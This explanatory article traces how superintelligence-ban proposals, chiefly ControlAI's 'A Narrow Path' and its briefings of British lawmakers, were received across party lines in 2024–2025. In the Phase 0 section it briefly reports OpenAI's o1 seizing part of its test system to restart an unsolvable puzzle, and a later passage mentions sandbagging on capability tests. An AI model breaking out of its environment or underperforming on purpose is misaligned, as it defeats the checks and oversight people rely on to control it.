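# How proposals to ban superintelligence were received across party lines, 2024–2025

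## What a superintelligence ban is, and why a partisan backlash was expected

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say that building it is their goal. A superintelligence ban would make developing it illegal, either permanently, for a fixed term, or until stated conditions are met. In 2024 and 2025, campaigners in the United States and Britain proposed several such bans. The idea found supporters on the left and the right in both countries, although many people who followed AI politics had expected it to divide the parties, as climate policy had.

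The wording of the definition comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A program that beats every mathematician at mathematics does not meet the definition, and neither does artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system about as good as people at almost any task. A law against superintelligence would therefore allow, at least in principle, a great deal of very capable AI.

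### Ban, pause, licensing and testing

Public argument about AI often runs together four demands, which differ in what they would stop on the day they took effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator who writes as TheZvi, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that a ban on superintelligence might stop almost nothing at first. The loudest critics of the October 2025 statement did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecast, any reasonable version of the ban would leave AI development largely alone during that time. The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close. It also assumes that lawmakers can draw the line in the right place, which is hard because a law has to forbid something that officials can check before the dangerous system exists. Most proposals limit training compute, the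 number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (measured in FLOP). Some also restrict a precursor capability, such as the ability to automate AI research, because it could lead to superintelligence. Lower thresholds would restrict more ordinary AI work as soon as the ban took effect.

A pause temporarily stops the training of AI systems above some level, which can be well short of superintelligence, and it takes effect immediately. If governments had enforced the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in March 2023, any company then training a model more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 would have had to stop for at least six months. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue, that products already on the market could stay there, and that the pause would affect a very small pool of developers.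 It suggested a threshold of training compute as one way to define "more powerful than GPT-4".

Under licensing, a developer needs official approval before training or releasing certain AI systems. When the rules took effect, every developer above the threshold would have to wait for approval, and those that satisfied the regulator could then continue. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, offered Congress one full licensing scheme, its *Model Legislation*, in April 2024. It combined permits with monitoring of AI hardware, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers.

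A requirement to test AI systems before release restricts their deployment but not their training. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal testing programme in September 2025. Developers would have to give the energy secretary their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that any developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of $1 million a day.

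Testing, licensing and bans overlap in practice, so two people can sign the same call for a ban while picturing quite different laws. Testing becomes licensing if officials can turn down a system that tests badly. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, saw the Hawley-Blumenthal bill that way, calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". A ban that ends once scientists agree on safety also looks a lot like a licence that nobody can yet get. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, the MIT professor and Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark defended the ban. When pressed on how a statute could define superintelligence, he said that it need not, and that companies would instead have to show an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US agency that approves medicines,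 that their systems were safe enough. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, and Tegmark did not dispute it.

Confusion over pauses has also persisted. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools that a slowdown would require. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The phrase "binding regulation" is also confusing because it covers any rules on AI developers that have the force of law. A politician can support it without agreeing to a ban, a pause or any other specific policy.

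### Two open letters in 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI labs to begin a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter's concerns included propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace people. The institute's staff drafted it in consultation with experts including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

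Opposition came from several sources, none of them a political party. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, called the proposal ill-advised in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* and urged optimists to answer the "doomsayers". Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, made the free-market case against it in Reason and compared the letter to earlier predictions of doom, such as Bertrand Russell's 1963 odds of three to one against human survival. A third group thought that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute between that group and the people most worried about future systems as a "nascent, identity-based conflict". Politicians, meanwhile, seemed to be converging on regulation. In a first reaction to the letter, *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, TheZvi pointed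 to a Fox News headline about Democrats and Republicans coalescing around calls to regulate AI.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement describes reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It proposes no law, deadline or halt, which made it easy to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Meta's leaders had not signed. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, also signed. Tegmark later invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign the 2025 call for a prohibition,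 and reported in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that none did.

Readers needed help telling the two letters apart from the start. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, introduced the extinction statement on the day it came out by contrasting it with the March call for a moratorium. According to Mowshowitz, critics kept blurring the two for years, using the pause letter as "a club" to mock anyone who suggested that advanced AI might be dangerous and pretending that all such people had wanted a pause in 2023 or wanted one now. Mowshowitz had declined to sign the pause letter but was at first glad that it existed, and by 2025 saw that gladness as a mistake, partly because the letter had weakened the extinction statement.

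This account comes from one side of the dispute, and nobody has measured how often this happened. But it fits what some critics wrote. Ng went from criticizing one proposal for a six-month pause to campaigning against pessimists in general. When the October 2025 statement appeared, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called it a "Stop AI" letter, although it did not propose restricting ordinary AI.

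### The parties in 2024 and 2025

In the United States, the Republican leadership turned against AI regulation before most voters had heard of superintelligence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas, and Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. That July, Trump called for a single federal rule and warned against "foolish rules". Ball quoted these remarks approvingly in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted* (2025). In August, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, had taken a public stand against warnings of runaway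 machines.

But Republicans were not united. In 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined two Democrats and an independent to propose a federal office that would review the most capable AI systems for risks such as biological and cyber attacks. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* praised it as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of such systems.

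A plainer split opened in mid-2025 over a plan to block state AI laws for ten years. House Republicans had passed the plan as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. It was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and Sacks and his White House colleague Michael Kratsios supported it. On 1 July the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The amendment came from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025), and Maria Cantwell, a Washington state Democrat, co-sponsored it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists the opponents outside Congress: 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations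 from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that the Republicans who broke with their party worried about deepfake videos, jobs and the rights of state governments. Those concerns have little to do with superintelligence. The margin of the vote also exaggerates the revolt. Blackburn had earlier agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* recounts how that deal collapsed during the final night of voting. Cruz then voted to strike the moratorium too. The episode does show that a Republican could publicly oppose the White House and the largest technology companies on AI and be joined by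 many others.

Republican states were also passing AI laws. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills that became state law in 2025, of which 136, or 62%, came from states Trump had won. Trump had won 31 of the 50 states, also 62%, so Republican states were passing AI laws at about the average rate. The federation said most state AI bills were narrow or had little substance. The Senate vote did not change the administration's position. Schneier and Sanders (2025) noted in an update to *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025.

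In Britain, by contrast, a Conservative government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so concern about extreme risks did not begin there as a left-wing cause. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election then promised binding regulation on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to do this. Although the promise fell well short of a ban, British campaigners could press the governing party to keep it.

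### The case for expecting a backlash

The forecast of a partisan backlash rests on two ideas from political science, elite cues and negative polarization. An elite cue is a signal from party leaders or trusted commentators that shows supporters where their side stands. Most people have no time to study a technical subject, so they look at who supports and opposes a proposal. Negative polarization means taking a position because the other side holds the opposite one. This can reverse the effect of a cue, as when a politician's praise for a measure turns voters who distrust that politician against it. Both effects should be strongest on a new subject, where few people have settled views.

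Together with the events above, these points made the forecast of a partisan backlash credible. Hardly any voters had a considered opinion on superintelligence in 2024. The Republican Party's leader had already described AI rules as an obstacle to American success, and its best-known voice on AI was attacking "doomers". A ban would need regulators, limits on large companies and probably a treaty, all of which American conservatives tend to dislike. Critics already had a label from 2023. If even a few prominent Democrats embraced the ban, Republicans would learn that their side opposed it, and every new endorsement from the left would then reduce support on the right. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described AI risk as "almost inevitably" turning into a left-right issue and compared it to climate change.

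In October 2025, Ball warned in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) that AI policy seemed to be "negatively polarizing" between "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly, and "safetyists", who put its dangers first. Ball thought this made productive compromise impossible and distracted both camps from the defenders of the status quo, who were shaping policy unwatched. Safetyists worried about the other side's super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), while accelerationists worried about a California transparency law that Ball considered mostly harmless. Two weeks earlier, in *The Future and Its Friends*, Ball (2025) had proposed that the two camps ally, beginning with a federal law to override problematic state rules on AI.

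But the quarrel Ball described was between two small groups of specialists, not political parties. It would become partisan only if Republicans lined up behind one group and Democrats behind the other, and Ball did not seem to expect this to happen in the obvious way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast on AI, he placed AI doomers "more at home on the political right" than on the left, where critics of the technology industry tend to doubt that it is about to build anything so momentous.

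Mowshowitz agreed with Ball that negative polarization was a danger but disagreed about how to respond. Some people, Mowshowitz argued, were trying to cause the polarization by treating any mention of extinction as a provocation that entitled them to fight every safety measure on principle. In Mowshowitz's view, keeping quiet and working only on small improvements would let those people decide what everyone else could say. It would also give up the main purpose of a public statement, which was to let people who opposed a rush to superintelligence discover how many others did. This is a good reason to speak, but the backlash could still come. Mowshowitz's own regret about the pause letter suggests that a badly chosen demand can do lasting damage.

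### Three signs of a partisan backlash

Whether a backlash came is a question of fact, and three observable signs help to settle it for each proposal.

The most direct sign of a partisan backlash is a party opposing the measure in its platform, or its leadership or a caucus telling members to reject it. Hostility from a company, a think tank or a single official, even one who works for a president, counts as a sign only when other members of the party start to follow.

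Polls clearly show a wide party gap when most supporters of one party favour a measure and most supporters of the other oppose it. When majorities of both parties are on the same side, a ten-point difference between them is ordinary in American polling and is little evidence of such a gap.

In legislatures, a partisan backlash would show up as sponsors or votes from only one party. A party-line vote is strong evidence, but a bill with a few sponsors from the same party is much weaker evidence, because most bills start with only a few supporters and go no further. The July 2025 vote on state AI laws does not show a partisan backlash by this measure, because both parties were on the winning side.

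All three signs can be missing simply because parties seldom organise against something their voters have not noticed. In 2024 and 2025 superintelligence had low salience, meaning that it mattered little to voters when they judged parties and candidates. A lack of opposition at that stage is weaker evidence of agreement than a lack of opposition after a hard public fight.

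## "A Narrow Path": ControlAI's October 2024 plan for a twenty-year ban

An early and detailed proposal for a superintelligence ban came from ControlAI, a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs. It campaigns against superintelligence and not against AI in general, and ControlAI calls its work in the United States strictly non-partisan. Its newsletter carried the plan, "A Narrow Path", on 2 October 2024, about a month before the US presidential election. Introducing it on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, wrote that they had found no other plan that tried to address the whole problem. (The last two names are forum usernames.)

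Miotti had worked on similar ideas before. *Taking control* (2023) combined a treaty that Miotti had drafted with two thresholds of training compute. Developing AGI above the higher threshold would be illegal, regulators would supervise work between the two, and work below the lower one would continue as before. The 2024 plan targets superintelligence instead of AGI. Its three phases, numbered from zero, are Safety, Stability and Flourishing.

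### Phase 0: no superintelligence for twenty years

In Phase 0, "A Narrow Path" proposes laws and institutions for countries to adopt immediately. It argues that these measures, if implemented properly, should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.

The 20 years are more a standard for judging the measures than an end date for the ban. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, released later that October, Miotti called the number "a forcing function" because anyone who names a figure has to ask whether the measures together would really hold for that long, not just whether they would help a bit. Miotti chose 20 because governments are slow to build institutions and the science needed to control such systems barely exists. Some people Miotti knew thought it too short. ControlAI estimated that superintelligence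 could arrive in three to 15 years, so the ban would have to last more than 15 years.

The plan has four safety conditions. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a two-page brief for governments based on the plan, gives them as prohibitions:

- No superintelligent AIs: it would be illegal for a system to "surpass human intelligence in general tasks".
- No unbounded AIs: nobody should develop or deploy a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument for why the AI will not use the capabilities that worry the regulator.
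- No environmental breakout: a system must not be able to escape its designated environment or reach outside systems and networks. This covers even authorised access, if the regulator judges its degree or scope to be unsafe by design.
- No AIs improving AIs: an AI must not improve another AI or build a new one, and the rule applies especially to AIs that humans did not write directly.

The ban in "A Narrow Path" covers more than the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to "significantly outperform all humans". It also prohibits systems that are only slightly better than people at general tasks. The plan's other three conditions restrict precursor capabilities.

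Miotti justified the rules on breakout and on AIs improving AIs by arguing that either ability would defeat every other safeguard. A system could escape its limits by leaving the environment where they apply or by building a successor without them. As an example of a breakout, Miotti cited a security test that OpenAI reported in September 2024, in which its o1 model was given a broken puzzle that could not be solved as set. The model gained control of part of the surrounding test system, started a new copy of the puzzle there and solved that. It did not leave the server, and Miotti acknowledged that people disagreed about whether this counted as breaking out.

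A literal ban on AIs improving AIs would outlaw a great deal of ordinary software, so ControlAI's rule applies to what it calls "found systems", which are AIs that developers obtained by mathematical optimization rather than wrote by hand. Modern language models are found systems. The rule is meant to stop found systems from improving other found systems. People could still improve AIs, and they could use handwritten code to optimize other handwritten code. Miotti's example of a clear violation was GPT-4 helping "considerably" with the development of GPT-5. Using an AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5 or to design chips would be legal, and courts would decide the cases in between.

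"Unbounded" is the least familiar of the four ideas. Engineers can calculate how much traffic a bridge will bear before building it, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, sometimes months after. Some narrow systems are easy to bound, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. Miotti thought developers could in principle bound a general-purpose system too, for instance by proving that its training data contained no chemistry, but said nobody had yet done it.

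### Licences, compute limits and a worked example

National regulators would enforce the conditions, mainly through licences. In the brief, ControlAI proposed that countries turn their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
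| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train | Present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that run above 10^17 FLOP per second | Track hardware and verify customers' identities |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Show that changes to the model comply with safety rules; approval is automatic if they add no significant capability |

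Suppose a developer wants to train a general-purpose model in 100 days with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than outside estimates for GPT-4. The run exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the developer applies for a training licence and submits its plans for reducing risk. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the data centre must perform at least 5.8 × 10^18 operations per second, which is 58 times the level at which its operator needs a compute licence.

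The developer must also comply with the four prohibitions, which apply to all AI systems, including those too small to need a licence. It can't let its current model do much of the engineering on the new one. It also needs a safety case, and the application would probably fail there, because the developer would have to bound a general-purpose system, which Miotti said nobody had done. The brief lets the regulator decide how much proof to demand. A strict regulator would halt new models of this kind at once, long before anyone came close to superintelligence. A lenient one might accept evidence about a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and let the training run go ahead.

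If the developer broke one of the prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete the model and pursue criminal charges. A safety board could also order a shutdown or change the thresholds.

Compute is an imperfect measure of ability, as Miotti admitted. Better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, and models such as o1 improve their answers by computing for longer after training, which a limit on training does not cover. ControlAI therefore proposed a second test, in which officials would compare an AI with human remote workers on the same tasks. An AI that did better than the workers would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used to train it. No such test existed, and Miotti wanted governments to start designing one.

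ControlAI also wanted a limit on the total computing power of any single data centre. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where "breakout time" means how long a country would need to build a bomb after deciding to break the rules. The two thresholds in the brief show how this works for AI. A data centre just below 10^17 FLOP per second, running flat out, would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would have that long to notice. A cheat could spread the work over many sites, but connections between distant data centres are slow, and Miotti expected the inefficiency, along with monitoring and sanctions, to deter most attempts. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, later drafted a treaty with compute limits of its own.)

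### Phases 1 and 2: lasting institutions and a science of intelligence

A country that obeyed these rules while its rivals ignored them would soon want to stop. Phase 1 is meant to prevent that with an international commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would track stocks of computing power and check that each country enforced the safety conditions. Countries would also monitor one another. Members would agree not to let the most dangerous systems spread, which would rule out publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful models.

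Countries that joined would also benefit from a joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. GUARD would do more advanced research than private companies were allowed to do, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. Once it had shown its results to be safe, it would share them with member countries. When the interviewer asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on receiving technology that might also be used as a weapon, Miotti replied that GUARD might have to release some of it only to governments.

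The interviewer also raised an objection that conservatives and libertarians might make, that an international body with power over what everyone on Earth may build is a form of authoritarian control. Miotti answered that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and few people call that totalitarian. Miotti added that letting dangerous AI spread would lead to more surveillance later, because governments would have to watch every household instead of a few large data centres. This argument depends on dangerous AI still needing large data centres. If ordinary computers became enough, enforcing the ban would require the surveillance Miotti hoped to avoid.

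Miotti pointed to the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the rapid bans on human cloning as evidence that rivals can cooperate. The convention is the weakest of these precedents because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret bioweapons programme after signing it.

In Phase 2, scientists would learn to build powerful AI that people can control, which ControlAI calls "transformative AI". It has in mind tools like AlphaFold on a larger scale, which could speed up science and automate some kinds of work. Researchers would first need a way to measure intelligence. Miotti compared the present situation to the time before thermometers, when people could tell that one thing felt hotter than another but not by how much. With a scale, regulators could find the level at which AI becomes dangerous, subtract a safety margin, as engineers do with bridges, and permit everything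 below the resulting limit. But intelligence may not be a single quantity like temperature, since AI systems already beat every human at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy.

### How specialists received it, and how politicians did not

Most of the published reaction came from people who already took extinction risk seriously, and they argued about the plan's design. In the comments under the LessWrong version of *A Narrow Path*, one reader argued that the ban on AIs improving AIs was not worth including because it addressed few dangers that the other conditions missed, or addressed them ineffectively. The reader also thought it would be too unpopular to implement unless ControlAI made it too weak to be useful, and preferred a plan with only the other three conditions. ControlAI replied that the definition of "found systems" limited the rule to a very small share of AI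 activity. ControlAI was then asked whether the definition didn't cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT.

The rule does cover ChatGPT, but it forbids only using such a system to improve another one, a much smaller set of activities. Those activities mattered a great deal to AI companies, however. Miotti noted in the podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic already said they used their own models to speed up their engineers. The objection has some force because a strict reading of the rule would have disrupted that work immediately, though a loose one would not have. The objection is weaker as a political forecast. AI developers would surely have disliked the rule, but the commenter gave no evidence that voters or politicians would.

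Another commenter thought the plan's main weakness was algorithmic progress, which regulators can't easily block by watching large data centres. A third checked the sources in the introduction and judged that about half of its factual claims were well supported. To show that AI could rival humanity, for example, ControlAI had cited an article in which a writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test. The commenter considered this normal for advocacy but below the forum's usual standard, and thought some of the poorly sourced claims were probably true anyway. One reader praised the summary as essentially right and wanted a further phase for raising human intelligence.

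In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), Anthony Aguirre called the plan more centralized and more reliant on prohibition than his own proposal. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute and also wants to prevent superintelligence, so even close allies differed over how much to forbid.

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited participants to look for flaws in the policies. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* preserves an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who examined all six. He criticised vague definitions, technically unsound rules on AI capabilities, an unfair licensing system and a lack of reasons for countries to join the treaty. He recommended supervising chips from the factory onwards and halting general-purpose AI until tools for analysing it caught up, but thought that even this would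 not guarantee 20 years. A reviewer singled out sandbagging, where an AI deliberately does badly on a test, as a problem that could defeat a comparison with remote workers.

Another participant looked at how the treaty would work in China and found that it would need a kind of independent regulator that the Chinese political system rarely allows. Local officials might protect a successful company from inspectors, and Beijing would have less reason to comply once it could make its own advanced chips. The participant suggested copying China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators answer to the state but international inspectors still check the sites.

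Politicians said almost nothing about the plan when it came out, and no party leader, congressional caucus or party-aligned newspaper in the United States or Britain seems to have taken a position on it. Miotti's interviews were with sympathetic hosts such as London Futurists, who assured listeners in *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* that this was "no anti-AI campaign". Politicians had no bill to vote on, and most had probably never heard of the document, so their silence is not evidence that they supported the plan or that it escaped a backlash.

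### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI then took the policies to politicians itself, launching the Direct Institutional Plan in March 2025. The plan is first to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and then to inform "every relevant person in the democratic process" and persuade them to take a public position. These people are lawmakers, ministers, civil servants, journalists and civic groups. According to a page archived by Longterm Wiki, ControlAI wanted a new approach because existing plans dealt with only parts of the problem, and did so "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically".

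ControlAI condensed *A Narrow Path* into short briefs, with versions for Britain, the United States and other countries. The main measures in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* are a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, a requirement to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and licensing. Individual countries would pass these laws first and then build support for a treaty.

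Anyone can take part without joining ControlAI. ControlAI's *How to Help* instructs Americans to contact public officials, explain the risk and offer them the US brief. Those who have approached more than five officials can ask ControlAI for advice. People with less time can use an online form to write to their senators, and ControlAI has a similar form for British voters to write to their MPs.

Briefing lawmakers one at a time suited an issue on which the parties had no settled position. Advocates could reach members of every party before any leader had told them what position to take, and they did not need a famous supporter whose name might put off the other side.

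Shortening the plan for lawmakers also changed its emphasis. ControlAI's generic brief proposes a new regulator with licensing as its core power. It lists superintelligence as one of four prohibited capabilities and does not mention the 20 years, the treaty or GUARD. In a British pilot, more than 20 parliamentarians from different parties backed the campaign in under three months. According to ControlAI, they recognized the risk of extinction and supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which stops short of endorsing a ban.

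## ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers

About 20 British parliamentarians backed ControlAI's pilot, and by May 2026 the number of supporters had grown to 125. Each had signed the same short statement, which ControlAI displays with their names. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and AI company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that specialised AIs boost growth and public services, but warns that superintelligent ones "would compromise national and global security". It calls on Britain to act by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

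That demand falls well short of a ban and is much milder than the warning before it. The promise it refers to is in Labour's 2024 manifesto, and a law requiring a few companies to test their models and report the results would arguably fulfil it. In the sentence about extinction, the signatories report what other people have said, so a politician could sign it while privately doubting them. The sentence about security is the only one in which the signatories make their own claim about superintelligence.

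The wording also gave each of the two largest parties its own reason to sign. Labour members could ask their government to keep its promise, while Conservatives could complain that it had not done so. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative peer who is not among the signatories, made that complaint in January 2026 without mentioning superintelligence. He was worried that companies did not know what rules to prepare for.

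### From a cold email to a public signature

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. According to Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), the group's advisers first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, and they then wrote to politicians more widely, including those who had shown no interest, and kept writing until they got an answer. García Martínez, who gave most of the briefings, reported that nobody was angry about the reminders and some were grateful for them.

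Lawmakers who agreed to meet received a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two advisers. About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. The briefings began with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and the list of people who had signed it, because an adviser who simply claimed that AI might cause human extinction would have had to prove it on the spot. The advisers then explained that the signatories were worried because developers grow AI systems from data and do not fully understand what goes on inside them. They also brought press cuttings and a YouGov poll on AI regulation. At the end, they asked the lawmaker to support the campaign publicly and suggest colleagues who might be interested.

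By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed the statement, even though staffers and MPs who saw it early on had warned that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction".

The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, Leticia García Martínez wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Support then grew steadily until the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, after which they began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get. The total passed 100 in December 2025. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) covered this as a call for tougher regulation. By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 42% of them to MPs or their staff, 35% to the House of Lords and 22% to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

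ControlAI later reported a success rate of 48.5% among politicians who did not already support the campaign when the meeting began. If that rate held for all of its roughly 160 meetings, the briefings produced about 78 signatures. About 47 other people must then have signed by email or decided before anyone briefed them. ControlAI attributes five to ten signatures to the 10,000 emails that members of the public sent through its website, so most of the rest probably came through colleagues.

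Neither rate can be applied to Parliament as a whole, because politicians chose whether to take the meeting, and those who thought the subject silly could ignore the email. García Martínez, an advocate who wanted the campaign to be non-partisan, had expected Labour and Conservative meetings to feel different but reported that they generally did not. According to García Martínez, a background in computer science, an interest in problems that need many countries to cooperate, or a child working in technology made more difference than party.

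### The signatories by party and chamber

ControlAI's public list in May 2026 had 120 distinct names, five fewer than the total it reported. They were 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The list does not give parties. Sorted by party and set against the seats each won in July 2024, the MPs look like this:

| Party | MPs who signed | Seats won in 2024 | Share of the party's MPs |
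| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalist) | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Others | 2 | 24 | 8% |
| All | 44 | 650 | 7% |

The campaign's support in the House of Commons leaned left. Labour held 63% of the seats and supplied 57% of the signatories, close to its share. The Conservatives held 19% of the seats but supplied only 7% of the signatories. The Greens and the two nationalist parties, all left of centre, held under 3% of the seats but supplied 30% of the signatories. Reform UK, the right-wing party that led national polls for most of 2025, had no signatories.

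Several of the Labour politicians listed, such as John McDonnell and Nadia Whittome, are on the left of the party and already often disagree with its leaders. Only three Conservatives are listed, but they are fairly well known. Sir John Whittingdale is a former culture secretary, Sir Desmond Swayne is a former minister, and Bob Blackman chairs the committee that represents Conservative backbenchers.

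The party balance is quite different among the 44 peers. About 17 of them (39%) are Conservatives, while the party held roughly a third of the seats in the House of Lords. Nine are crossbenchers, who belong to no party, and eight are Labour. One of the Conservatives, Viscount Camrose, was the minister for AI in Rishi Sunak's government. The campaign's claim to have support on the right therefore depends mostly on unelected peers.

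Most peers sit for life. They have no constituents and face no party selection, so they risk little by supporting a cause that sounds strange. They can ask questions, start debates and amend bills, and many have run government departments, but the Commons can overrule them. Their support shows that experienced Conservatives could take the subject seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that a Conservative MP could do so without upsetting voters or the party.

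MPs also risked little by signing, since they had no bill to vote for and no spending to defend. The main risk was looking foolish, and that fell as the list grew, so the first ten names are better evidence of conviction than the last ten.

### How the campaign compares with others

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user lgonza and a co-author compared the recruitment of ControlAI's campaign up to 5 May 2026 with that of eight other British campaigns. They looked at how many people each campaign had recruited, how long it took, how many staff it used, how much it asked of supporters and what advantages it started with. They judged ControlAI's outreach to be among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics and recommended giving it more money.

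The evaluation was hardly independent. Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. The evaluators disclosed all this and invited criticism.

ControlAI's case is strongest on how few staff it used and how new the issue was to legislators. About three people did the parliamentary work. When they started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. By contrast, Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency.

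The case for ControlAI's speed is weaker, because the total of 125 mixes MPs with peers and devolved members. Ninety-three of the 125 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two chambers, so ControlAI won the support of about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour won over 192 MPs in about five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, won over 87 in about 12 months, though it had a sympathetic press and well-connected leaders. The 16-month period also makes ControlAI look faster, because the evaluators count from December 2024, while García Martínez counts meetings from September.

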